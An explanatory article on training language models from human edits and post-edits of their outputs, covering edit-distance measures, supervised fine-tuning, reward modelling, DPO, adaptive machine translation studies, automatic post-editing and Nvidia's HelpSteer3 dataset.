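# Human edits and rewrites of model outputs as training signal

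## What an edit is and how a model can be trained on it

A language model is a program that writes text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities it has learned. People who use one to write emails, translate manuals or draft medical notes often edit the output before using it. These edits contain information about what the model got wrong, and developers can train the model on them so that later drafts need less editing. More commonly, human feedback comes from people hired to write good answers from scratch or to say which of two answers is better.

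Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, write an edit record as a triple $(x, y, y')$. Here $x$ is the prompt and any other context the model had, such as an open document or a calendar, $y$ is the model's draft, and $y'$ is the text after the person's edits. If the person changes nothing, then $y' = y$, which they call an empty edit. Empty edits can make up much of a dataset. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained a model on corrected machine translations, and 5,263 of their 9,290 English–Russian records contained no change, compared with 448 of 7,000 for English–German. They also note that translation teams typically discard the raw machine output once they have published the corrected version. That leaves only $x$ and $y'$, which are enough for training by imitation but for few other training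 methods.

Suppose a user asks for an email saying that the meeting has moved to Thursday. The model drafts, "The meeting is moved to Thursday. Please kindly confirm your attendance." The user then learns that the meeting has been moved again and edits the draft to "The meeting is moved to Friday. Please confirm."

The number of edits in this example depends on the definition. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, defines an edit as one coherent insertion, deletion or substitution that leaves well-formed text on both sides. By that definition, the user made three edits when they changed the day, removed "kindly" and removed "your attendance". *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), which studies doctors' corrections to clinical notes, defines an "atomic edit" as the smallest change that one intention explains.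 That gives two edits here, a corrected date and a trimmed request. Most work on training uses "edit" more loosely, for the whole step from $y$ to $y'$. The record doesn't include the user's motives, so anyone who wants them has to infer them from the two texts.

### Who edits, and for whom

Some edits come from paid annotators who follow instructions. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at Nvidia with over 7,000 annotators from more than 80 countries. One group commented on a model's answers, and a separate group edited the answers to follow the comments. The editors did not receive answers that needed a complete rewrite, or answers that most annotators found perfectly helpful, since those left little to improve. Edits that followed the editor's own opinion instead of the comments count as bad edits in the dataset. On average, bad edits shortened an answer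 by 122 characters, while good ones lengthened it by about 32. Wang and colleagues suspect that annotators cut text partly because deleting is easier than writing.

For the models described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had annotators pick the better of two answers and, for some prompts, improve it by rewriting it or telling the model what to fix. For those prompts, this gave Meta three answers, ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen and rejected.

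Other edits come from people who need the text themselves, like the sender of the email, and who aren't paid to correct it. Misra and colleagues argue that these edits are cheap, and also reasonably good because the user has a stake in the result. But that stake gives users no reason to keep editing once the text is good enough for them, or to keep their personal taste out of it. Under the Nvidia rules, an editor who deleted "kindly" just because they like short emails would have made a bad edit, but when a user makes the same deletion in their own email, it may be the most useful thing in the record.

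Professional post-editing, the correction of machine translations by hand, falls between the two. The post-editor works for a client and to a standard, but the text is meant for readers. The Russian records that Berger and colleagues used came from Microsoft's work translating Office. Because companies seldom publish their logs, many experiments replace the person with a simulated user, a second language model that is given preferences in its prompt and edits according to them.

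### Counting the changes

The usual measure of an edit's size is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The example below counts the edits to the email in words.

| Draft | Edited text | Operation | Count so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is moved to | The meeting is moved to | none | 0 |
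| Thursday | Friday | substitution | 1 |
| Please | Please | none | 1 |
| kindly | | deletion | 2 |
| confirm | confirm | none | 2 |
| your | | deletion | 3 |
| attendance | | deletion | 4 |

Turning the draft into the edited text takes at least four operations. The edited text is three words shorter, which requires at least three deletions, and it contains "Friday", which is not in the draft and requires at least one more operation.

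Four operations change a two-line email more than a ten-page report, so researchers often divide the number of operations by the length of the text. Misra and colleagues divide by the length of the draft, here 11 words, which gives 4/11 or 0.36. Dividing by the 8 words of the edited text, as translation researchers do in a measure called HTER, gives 0.5. The choice matters most when an edit changes the length substantially. The score can pass 1 only if the person lengthened the text, when dividing by the draft's length, or shortened it, when dividing by the edited length. The ratio also depends on the unit, since counting the two full stops separately gives the draft 13 items and lowers the first ratio to 0.31. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, count in tokens and do not divide by length, because they want the total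 effort a user spends over many drafts.

None of these variants measures how much an edit changes the meaning. The wrong day would have sent people to an empty room, but correcting it is only one of the four operations, and the rest are trimming. The imbalance is greater when counted in characters, with 4 for the correction and 23 for the trimming. Lan and colleagues point out that methods of this kind work on the surface of the text, don't separate different kinds of changes, and don't detect when text has moved. For example, swapping the draft's two sentences without changing a word would count as 10 operations, more than twice as many as the real edit.

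### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest use of the record is to treat $y'$ as the right answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that a given target text becomes more probable after a given prompt. It does so by lowering this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi(y'_i \mid x, y'_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model, and $\pi(y'_i \mid x, y'_{<i})$ is the probability it gives to the $i$-th token of the edited text, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the least likely tokens influence training most. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use the same formula when they first train a model on large amounts of text. The main differences are the data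 and the masking, which leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to answer users' prompts rather than predict them.

The formula doesn't include the draft. Seven of the eight words in the edited email were also in the draft, and the model probably already gave most of them a high probability. The model learns about the deletions only indirectly. Training makes "confirm" more probable after "Please", and because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, "kindly" and the other alternatives become slightly less probable. Training also makes "Friday" more probable after a prompt that contains "Thursday", a change that Jeong and colleagues would call ungrounded because nothing in the prompt supports it.

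### Comparisons and rewards

A second family of methods starts from pairs. In a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a typical case. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check recent sources. The human judge preferred the second. To learn from many such verdicts, researchers assume that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that people choose the higher-scoring answer most of the time but not always. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes this precise:

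$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it.

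To estimate the rewards, developers usually take a language model, have it output a single number in place of a next word, and train it to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

on each pair, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. The result is a reward model.

An edit record yields such a pair without a judge, with $y'$ as $y_w$ and $y$ as $y_l$. Berger and colleagues note that the two texts in a preference pair usually exist before anyone compares them, whereas a post-editor writes $y'$ with the intention of improving on $y$. The two texts are also far more alike than the two answers about South Africa, which narrows down what the preference could be about. But a reward model cannot learn from the email pair alone whether "Friday" or the shorter request earned the higher score. Only differences that recur over many pairs can separate the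 two.

### Reinforcement learning from a reward

Once there is a reward, a developer can have the model write answers of its own, score them, and make high-scoring answers more probable. This is reinforcement learning. In its standard form for language models the aim is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the new model's answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable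 only for texts like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd texts that score well but that people don't like.

The reward can also be computed without comparisons. Misra and colleagues use the negative of the edit distance, which gives the email draft a reward of −0.36. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new drafts that no person has edited, so they fit a second model to predict from $x$ and $y$ how much editing a draft would need, and train against that prediction. This reward carries less information than a target text, because a score of −0.36 does not identify which words to change, and whether it is good or bad depends on how much editing other drafts for similar prompts have needed.

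### Direct preference optimization

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. The objective above has a known best solution. It is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

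$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice nobody can compute it cheaply, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two language models and the pair. For an edit record it reads:

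$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Lowering the loss raises the probability of the edited text relative to the draft, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight. At the start, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that the edited text is better is 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the edited email and halves that of the draft. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Meta used for Llama 3, the implied chance rises only to 0.53, so further training continues to move the two probabilities apart.

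Supervised fine-tuning trains on the whole edited text, while DPO's training signal starts where the two versions first differ. In the email pair, the first five words are identical, so their contributions to the DPO loss cancel exactly and the signal starts at "Friday" versus "Thursday". But DPO's preference label is the same whether the editor moved a comma or rewrote the whole text.

Both answers in a preference pair usually come from the model, but in an edit record only the draft does. Misra and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry form still holds if users satisfy a balance condition: the probability that a user turns $y$ into $y'$, divided by the probability of the reverse edit, must equal the ideal model's probability of $y'$ divided by its probability of $y$. Someone who tends to cut "kindly", for example, must be correspondingly unlikely to add it to a draft that lacks it. That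 sounds plausible for matters of taste, but their experiments use simulated users, so whether people edit this way remains open.

Developers combine these methods. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. In the September 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning as the constant first step. He judges that reinforcement learning, though much harder to build, still wins out over simpler alternatives such as DPO.

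### The email, read four ways

Gao and colleagues use edits without changing the model's parameters. They assume that a user's edits reflect a latent preference, which the user has not stated but a short description could capture. They ask a language model to write that description and add it to later prompts.

If the edited email is treated as a correct answer, the model is trained to reproduce all of it, including the new day, Friday. If it is used in a preference pair, it ranks above the draft, but the pair doesn't show which changes made it better. If the edit is treated as a quantity to minimize, it comes to 0.36 of the draft's length, and three quarters of that is from fixing wordiness. If the edit is used as evidence of what this person likes, the three deletions suggest that they prefer short emails, and the new day is irrelevant.

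## Treating the edited text as a correct answer: post-edited translations

Training on edited text as if it were the right answer has its longest history in machine translation. Companies have employed people to correct machine output for decades, because clients need publishable text and correcting is usually faster than translating from scratch. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), a study of ways to collect translation data, cites earlier experiments in which translators not only worked faster but also made fewer mistakes when they edited machine output.

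Every finished post-editing job leaves a record that includes a translation a professional was willing to deliver and the client has already paid for. A developer can therefore use it as a reference translation at no extra cost. It is in the subject area and house style that the system has to handle, and its wording is close to what the system could have produced itself.

Training on these post-edits takes one of two forms. In batch training, the developer gathers thousands of them, runs supervised fine-tuning with the source as the prompt and the post-edit as the target, and replaces the old model with the new one. In online adaptation, the model changes after every sentence. Karimova, Simianer and Riezler (2017), in *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits*, describe the loop: the system receives sentence $x_t$, outputs a translation, receives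 the post-edit $y'_t$, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ before it translates the next sentence:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x_t, y'_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Turchi, Negri and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Learning from Human Post-Edits for Neural Machine Translation*, give two arguments for updating a model this way. The system can adapt to a new user or subject during the work, and small steps need less computing than retraining.

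### Updating after every sentence

Online adaptation predates neural translation. Bertoldi, Simianer and colleagues (2014), in *Online adaptation to post-edits for phrase-based statistical machine translation*, built it for phrase-based systems, which assembled translations from a table of short phrases and their statistics. Turchi and colleagues then tried several online strategies on a neural system and found significant improvements over a system that was not updated in two language pairs.

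Those neural experiments simulated live editing with existing translations or post-edits, so the corrections did not depend on what the adapted system had just written. Karimova and colleagues ran the first study of a neural system with people in the loop. They had 29 translation students post-edit German translations of 105 short English patent documents, 2,209 sentences in total. For each document, one student corrected the output of a static system, and a different student corrected the output of a system that was updating on that student's edits.

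| Measure | Static system | Change with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| HTER, edits per 100 words | 35.5 | −5.0 |
| BLEU against the student's post-edit | 47.2 | +6.7 |
| BLEU against the patent's published translation | 20.8 | +1.8 |
| Keystrokes and clicks per sentence | 73 | −12 |
| Student's rating of the draft, 0–100 | 44 | +6 |
| Editing time per character | 812 ms | −30 ms |

BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. All the changes are statistically significant except the last, a difference of 30 milliseconds per character. That difference is much smaller than the students' improvement with practice, since by the fifth day they needed 236 milliseconds less per character than on the first. The other figures might simply reflect students editing less when they used the adaptive system. The gain against the published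 translations is small, but it is the best check on this possibility because those translations were fixed before the experiment began.

Online adaptation helps where a text is repetitive, as technical documents are. One patent in the study describes a cutting machine with blades, which the static system translated as *Schaufeln*, the blades of a turbine or a shovel. A student changed this to *Klingen*, knife blades. The adaptive system also wrote *Schaufeln* in the first sentence but had switched to *Klinge* by the second. In another patent, it translated "image recorder" in the title as *Bildlautsprecher*, roughly "image loudspeaker", but after the correction it used the student's term, *Bildaufnahmeapparat*, for the rest of the abstract. In the same abstract it translated "endoscope" as "impedance", but the word occurs only once, so the system had no chance to use a correction later in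 that document.

Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors*, repeated the exercise with three professional translators working from English into Spanish in their usual software. The texts were two descriptions of medical equipment, 150 sentences each. Each update took 0.45 seconds, too short to interrupt the translators. HTER fell from 39.5 to 34.2 on one document and from 38.4 to 34.2 on the other, though only the second drop was statistically significant. Editing time fell from 37.9 to 30.4 seconds per sentence on the first document, but one translator edited the adaptive version and the other two edited the static one, so the difference may only reflect how fast each translator worked. Editing time hardly changed on the second document.

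The translators weren't told which system they were using, but all three guessed correctly afterwards. They reported that a correction to a product name or a grammatical structure usually carried over to the next segment, so most of the remaining changes were stylistic. They also said the system sometimes "forgot" a specialist term or made up a word. Etchegoyhen, Ponce and colleagues explain in *Online Learning over Time in Adaptive Neural Machine Translation* that learning from single sentences typically requires a higher learning rate, which can damage the model's quality over time. A study of 150 sentences is too short to show much of this damage.

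### Post-edits against independent translations

A developer who wants correct answers could also use ordinary translations, written by someone who never saw the machine's version. The case for preferring post-edits is that a sentence has many good translations, and the one an independent translator picks will differ from the model's output in many places where the model made no mistake. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the translator's wording in all of these places. A post-editor mostly leaves acceptable wording alone, so a larger share of the differences are corrections.

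The patent study gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. The static system's output needed about 35 edits per 100 words to match the student's post-edit and 56 to match the published translation of the same patent. The extra 21 are largely changes that the student did not think worth making. The students' post-edits were 55 edits per 100 words away from the published translations, hardly closer than the raw machine output, so word overlap with a published translation barely distinguishes corrected text from uncorrected text. Domingo and colleagues found a similar gap between the two kinds of reference, with 54 edits against an independent reference and 39.5 against post-edits on the first document.

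The most direct test of whether models learn more from post-edits as a result is *Confidence-based Active Learning Methods for Machine Translation* (Logacheva and Specia, 2014). Logacheva and Specia used 10,881 French sentences, each with an independent English translation, a machine translation and a post-edit of that machine translation. They trained phrase-based systems of three sizes, added either the independent translations or the post-edits to the training data, and measured BLEU on other news texts.

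| Sentence pairs in the starting system | BLEU at the start | With independent translations added | With post-edits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15.09 | 18.65 | 20.44 |
| 50,000 | 20.22 | 20.91 | 22.01 |
| 150,000 | 22.41 | 22.95 | 23.21 |

The post-edits gave better results at every size, even though they corrected a different system's output. Better translators are an unlikely explanation, because Potet, Esperança-Rodier and colleagues had gathered the corrections through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs (*Collection of a Large Database of French-English SMT Output Corrections*). In *Towards a better understanding of statistical post-editing*, Potet, Besacier and colleagues also saw a slight advantage for post-edits over professional references when they trained a system to correct machine translations automatically.

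But the advantage in the table shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.3 as the starting system grows, and all three systems were tiny by present standards. Logacheva and Specia suggest that post-edits stay closer to the source sentence, which makes it easier to match French words with English ones and extract good phrases. This explanation doesn't apply to neural models, which don't build phrase tables.

There is less evidence for neural systems. Before their user study, Domingo and colleagues ran the same two documents with independent translations in place of post-edits. Adaptation lowered the number of edits per 100 words by 5.5 on the first document and 1.1 on the second, compared with 5.3 and 4.2 when people did the editing. Post-edits helped more only on the second document, and the figures are not strictly comparable because they scored each run against its own kind of text. The claim that post-edits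 teach more is plausible and has some support, but none of these studies tested it by training a large language model on both kinds of translation of the same sentences.

One argument against treating post-edits as correct answers is that they keep traces of the machine draft. *Beyond Human-Only* cites a 2019 finding by Toral that post-edits use simpler and more uniform language than translations from scratch. A model that imitates post-edits will learn to write this way too.

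The number of corrections a draft needed appears to be a poor guide to how much a model will learn from imitating the corrected version. Logacheva and Specia added post-edited sentences in batches, starting with those that had the highest HTER, and this did worse than adding the same number of words from sentences picked at random. Part of the problem is that HTER divides errors by sentence length, so one error gives a five-word sentence a score of 0.2 and a twenty-word sentence a score of 0.05. However, choosing sentences by the number of errors also did worse than random selection.

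### Post-edits for language models

Large language models can translate without any training on post-edits, so the gain from such training depends on what the model can already do. Berger and colleagues fine-tuned Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on the German and Russian post-edits described earlier, and scored the results with XCOMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality. For German, the machine drafts in the data scored 92.8 and the post-edits 95.6. The model scored 94.3 before fine-tuning, which was already better than the drafts, and 95.6 afterwards. For Russian, it rose from 85.5 to 95.3, again matching the post-edits, but much of that gain came from learning to do the task, because before fine-tuning the model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the sentence.

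A few thousand post-edits were thus enough to bring the model up to the quality of the post-edits. A model's general ability helps less with a company's own vocabulary, and this is where imitating post-edits has had its best recent result. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) used English–German post-edits from the software company SAP. SAP's term dictionary often permits several translations of one English term. It lists 27 for "transfer", depending on whether someone is moving goods, data or a phone call. The researchers collected 123,518 sentences in which the machine had used one permitted term and the post-editor had replaced it with another.

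Fine-tuning a Tower model with 7 billion parameters on these post-edits raised the share of terms that matched the post-editor's choice from 36.1% to 53.7%. General translation quality, measured by COMET, also rose from 78.7 to 83.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, matched the post-editor on 43.5% of terms. Adding the dictionary entries to its prompt lowered that share to 37.1%, even though it then used a permitted term 98.2% of the time. The post-edits provided the information about which term belongs where. Some of the remaining error may be impossible for any model to eliminate, because the company's post-editors don't all choose the same terms.

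Training a model to imitate post-edits stops helping once the model translates better than the post-edits do. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, describe this situation at Amazon, where the available post-edits correct the output of older translation systems. Post-editors fix a draft without rewriting it, so their versions keep much of the old system's wording. A new language model may be better than these post-edits in most respects but still worse in a few, such as following the house style. The paper calls such data stale. Collecting new post-edits for every new model would cost too much in a business that translates millions of segments a month.

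They fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on 24,000 English–Hindi post-edits, chosen for their improvements in style and punctuation, and had another language model check the output on seven points. The share of segments that passed on fluency rose by 12.1 percentage points. But the pass rate fell by 3.3 points on terminology and 1.7 on legal requirements, and the share that passed all seven checks rose by only 1.8 points. Their own method raised that last share by 14.9 points with the same data. It compares the post-edit with the draft without pulling the model towards either, and penalises the model for moving away from its own original translation. The post-edits evidently contained useful information that plain imitation mostly failed to extract.

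Online adaptation avoids stale corrections because each one is made to text the current model has just written. According to *CHORUS* (2026), a paper on designing tools for professional translators, recent adaptive systems store not only whole post-edits for reuse but also individual edits, accepted and rejected suggestions, and labels for types of error.

Fresh corrections can also come from models instead of human post-editors. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe a translation model from the company Cohere and call human post-edits scarce and hard to scale. After the first stage of training, their model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so it had little left to learn from most of them. They had the model draft a translation, a second model mark the errors and a third fix them, and repeated the marking and fixing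 up to ten times. If the second model found no error in the draft, they dropped the document. They use the results mainly as preference pairs. They keep the older idea that a correction is most useful when it repairs the model's own mistakes, but the corrections now reflect another model's judgement of what a good translation is.

### What happens to the draft

In their 2024 study of German and Russian, Berger and colleagues object that a post-edit also records what the editor judged to be wrong with the draft, and that supervised fine-tuning loses this information because it never uses the draft. To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to drafts and post-edits before and after training, excluding pairs with no edits.

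Training on the post-edits also made the drafts more probable. The two texts share most of their words, and the researchers suspect that the model also represents them similarly internally, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. In German, the post-edits still gained slightly more probability than the drafts. The model gave the post-edit a higher average probability per token than the draft in 57.8% of test pairs before training and 61.7% afterwards. In Russian, this share fell from 59.5% to 57.2%, a change within the margin of error, and the drafts gained more probability than the post-edits. This may be partly because many Russian records were unedited, so the "correct answer" was raw machine output.

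The terminology study found the same weakness in the translations themselves. All 123,518 training examples corrected a wrong term, yet the fine-tuned model repeated the original system's exact mistake 34.4% of the time. The loss covers every word of a sentence, and the corrected term is only one or two of them. Continued training with a loss that counted only the terms raised accuracy from 53.7% to 56.1% but lowered COMET from 83.1 to 82.7. The best setting, which also trained the model against the draft's wrong term, reached 56.3% accuracy.

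The additional gain from the draft looks very small here. But the researchers had already used the drafts to find the sentences in which a post-editor had changed a term, so a company that had kept only its published translations could not have built this training set.

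## Training a model to make the edits

A developer who has kept the drafts can also train a model to correct them. The model receives the prompt and the draft together and learns to produce the edited text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = -\sum_i \log \pi(y'_i \mid x, y, y'_{<i})$$

This loss differs from the supervised fine-tuning loss only in the added $y$, but it trains an editor instead of a writer. From the email example, an editor learns to drop "kindly" when a draft contains "Please kindly confirm". It can do this to drafts from any source, including commercial systems the developer can't retrain. The disadvantages are that every text needs a second pass and that the editor has to decide whether a draft needs changing.

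### Automatic post-editing

*Statistical Phrase-based Post-editing* (Simard, Goutte and Isabelle, 2007) describes an early editor of this kind. The data came from Job Bank, a Canadian government website that by law had to publish every job advertisement in English and French. As many as 20 people worked full-time correcting the output of a commercial rule-based translation system, which kept making the same mistakes. Simard and colleagues trained a phrase-based translation system to translate the raw machine output into corrected text in the same language. Training required fewer than 500,000 words of corrections, less than Job Bank processed in a week. The table gives the number of edits per 100 words that the output still needed.

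| System | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| Phrase-based system, translating directly | 53.7 | 43.9 |
| Rule-based system plus phrase-based editor | 47.3 | 41.0 |

The editor improved on both the rule-based system and the same software trained to translate the advertisements directly. But when Simard and colleagues used it to correct a phrase-based translator trained on the same Job Bank data, the number of edits didn't change in either translation direction. With a translator trained on parliamentary debates, the editor reduced the number from 80.1 to 57.7 for French to English. An automatic editor seems to help when its training data contains something the translator's data lacked.

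As translation systems improved, editing models had less to add. Kocmi and colleagues describe competitions at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) in which teams trained these models on human post-edits of an unknown system's output. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) recall in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that neural editing models improved phrase-based translations but at first had trouble improving neural ones.

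One response was to give the editing model more information. In *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, Ki and Carpuat (2024) gave Llama 2 models the location, type and severity of errors in a draft. With prompting alone, these annotations helped little more than a general request to improve the translation, but they did help after fine-tuning. Chinese–English drafts scored 0.70 on COMET. Edits by a model fine-tuned without annotations scored 0.72, and edits by a model fine-tuned with them scored 0.76. For English–German, however, a model prompted with ten examples, without fine-tuning, did as well as the fine-tuned one.

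The marks in the fine-tuning experiments came from human annotators, which limits their practical use. XCOMET can mark errors automatically, but it marked the same words as the annotators in only 33 of 200 German translations.

Ki and Carpuat also had the untuned models edit 200 translations in which annotators had found no errors, and the scores fell slightly. *LangMark* (2025), a dataset from the translation company Welocalize and Duke University, shows how much this tendency to make good translations worse matters. Its 206,983 records, in seven languages, all come from the marketing texts of one software company, whose translation system was already adapted to its material. Many of the corrections depend on context, as in a German draft where the system had translated a sales "pitch" with the word for tar.

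*LangMark* gave each language model a draft translation and 20 similar sentences with their corrected translations. GPT-4o improved the average score in six of the seven languages, and no other model did so in more than four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the drafts that needed work than GPT-4o did, but it also changed many that were fine, and its versions scored below the drafts in every language. All of these models date from 2024. The 20 examples also gave the models little help in deciding when to edit, because they left out the original drafts and so didn't show how often the linguists had accepted one unchanged.

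By the 2025 competition, language models had written most of the translations to be corrected, and editors again struggled to improve them. Four of the six submissions lowered the average quality score. The winner raised it by 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1 by having a language model retranslate the sentence. Lavie and colleagues compare these results to the earlier difficulty with neural translations. The three teams prompted existing models and did not train an editor on post-edits, so the results don't show how much human corrections could still add. WMT's main evaluation tasks for 2026 include finding translations that contain no errors, but no longer include correction.

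Companies still train models to edit drafts. Kocmi and colleagues trained Cohere's translation model to correct drafts at inference time, but the edits it learned from came from a stronger language model. They scored each draft and its revision automatically and kept only the pairs in which the revision scored much higher.

### HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3, Nvidia's dataset of comments and edits by separate groups of annotators, applies the same idea to general writing. Wang and colleagues aimed to improve answers by using more computation on each one. One model drafts an answer, a second comments on it, and a third edits the draft to follow the comments.

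Most of the prompts came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and a range of other models wrote the answers. Three to five annotators commented on each answer in two to ten sentences, and the editors received the three comments that agreed most about how helpful the answer was. The editors also wrote a summary of their changes. Nobody had recorded which comments an editor used, so Wang and colleagues had a language model check each comment against the summary, dropped those the summary didn't address, and made three datasets from the results.

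| Dataset | Answers | What the model receives | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 81,642 | Prompt and answer | To write a comment |
| Edits | 14,461 | Prompt, answer and comments | To write the edited answer |
| Edit preferences | 3,274 | The same, plus two possible edits | To score the better edit higher |

Editing lengthened answers containing code by 782 characters on average, probably because editors added explanations and handled unusual cases. In the other categories, the average length changed by less than 100 characters.

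Wang and colleagues tested their system mainly on Arena Hard, a set of difficult questions on which a language model judges the answers. Their drafting model scored 85.0 by itself and 87.0 after one round of comments and editing. The score rose to 91.0 with eight drafts per question, about 16 useful comments on each draft, and a reward model to choose the best edited answer. A newer model for choosing the answer raised it to 92.7. That was the highest score on the benchmark as of 5 March 2025, ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4, though the lead over R1 was within the margin of error.

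Part of the gain came from producing many answers and choosing among them. Picking the best of 16 unedited drafts took about as much compute and scored 88.5, so editing accounts for at most 4.2 of the 7.7 points gained, and some of those 4.2 points came from the newer selection model. In a small test, human judges rated the edited answer better for 16 of 44 prompts, worse for 7, and no different for the other 21.

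On Arena Hard, an editor trained on edits with comments scored 86.4. One trained on the same edits without comments scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited drafts. On AlpacaEval, which has easier questions, the editor without comments raised the score from 57.6 to 67.4, more than the editor with comments did. Edits alone can apparently teach a model general improvements that suit simple answers, but improving answers to difficult questions seems to require a person or another model to identify what is wrong with the particular draft.

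A model can also be trained to produce the edited answers without an editor. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these answers, and its Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 88.8. Much of that improvement may come from the original drafts, since a stronger model had written them.

### Ignored comments and copied drafts

Many of the early editors disagreed with the comments and ignored them. When the researchers inspected cases of disagreement, they found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. The researchers think this is because an editor who accepts a serious criticism has to rewrite the text, while a commenter can raise one without doing that work. They had the bad edits redone, which gave them both a bad and a good edit of the same answer.

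The second problem was that, after supervised fine-tuning, the model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. None of the human editors had done this. Wang and colleagues suspect that the loss is responsible. The loss is summed over tokens, and human editors keep most of the draft, especially at the beginning, so a model that copies the draft already predicts most tokens correctly.

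Always choosing the most probable next token, as the model did in these tests, may make this worse. Suppose there are ten places where an edit could begin, and at each one the model gives a probability of 0.2 to departing from the draft. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities would produce at least one change 89% of the time, but always picking the most probable token would produce none.

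Supervised fine-tuning has no direct way to mark an unchanged copy of the draft as wrong. The preference dataset does, because half of its pairs rank a good edit above the unchanged draft. The other half rank a good edit above one that ignored the comments. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs and then used it to train the editing model with reinforcement learning. They compared each edit's score with the average score of the model's other edits of the same answer.

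After this step, the model no longer returned unchanged answers. The effect on quality was small. The Arena Hard score rose from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 64.4 to 62.8. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to longer answers, which AlpacaEval penalises.

### Predicting a programmer's next edit

Some code assistants predict a programmer's next change without being asked. In an example from *NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a programmer adds an accessibility label to the shared definition of a button. The assistant then suggests the matching change in each component that uses the definition, and the programmer accepts each one by pressing Tab. Here the draft is the programmer's own unfinished code, and the edited text is that code after the next change.

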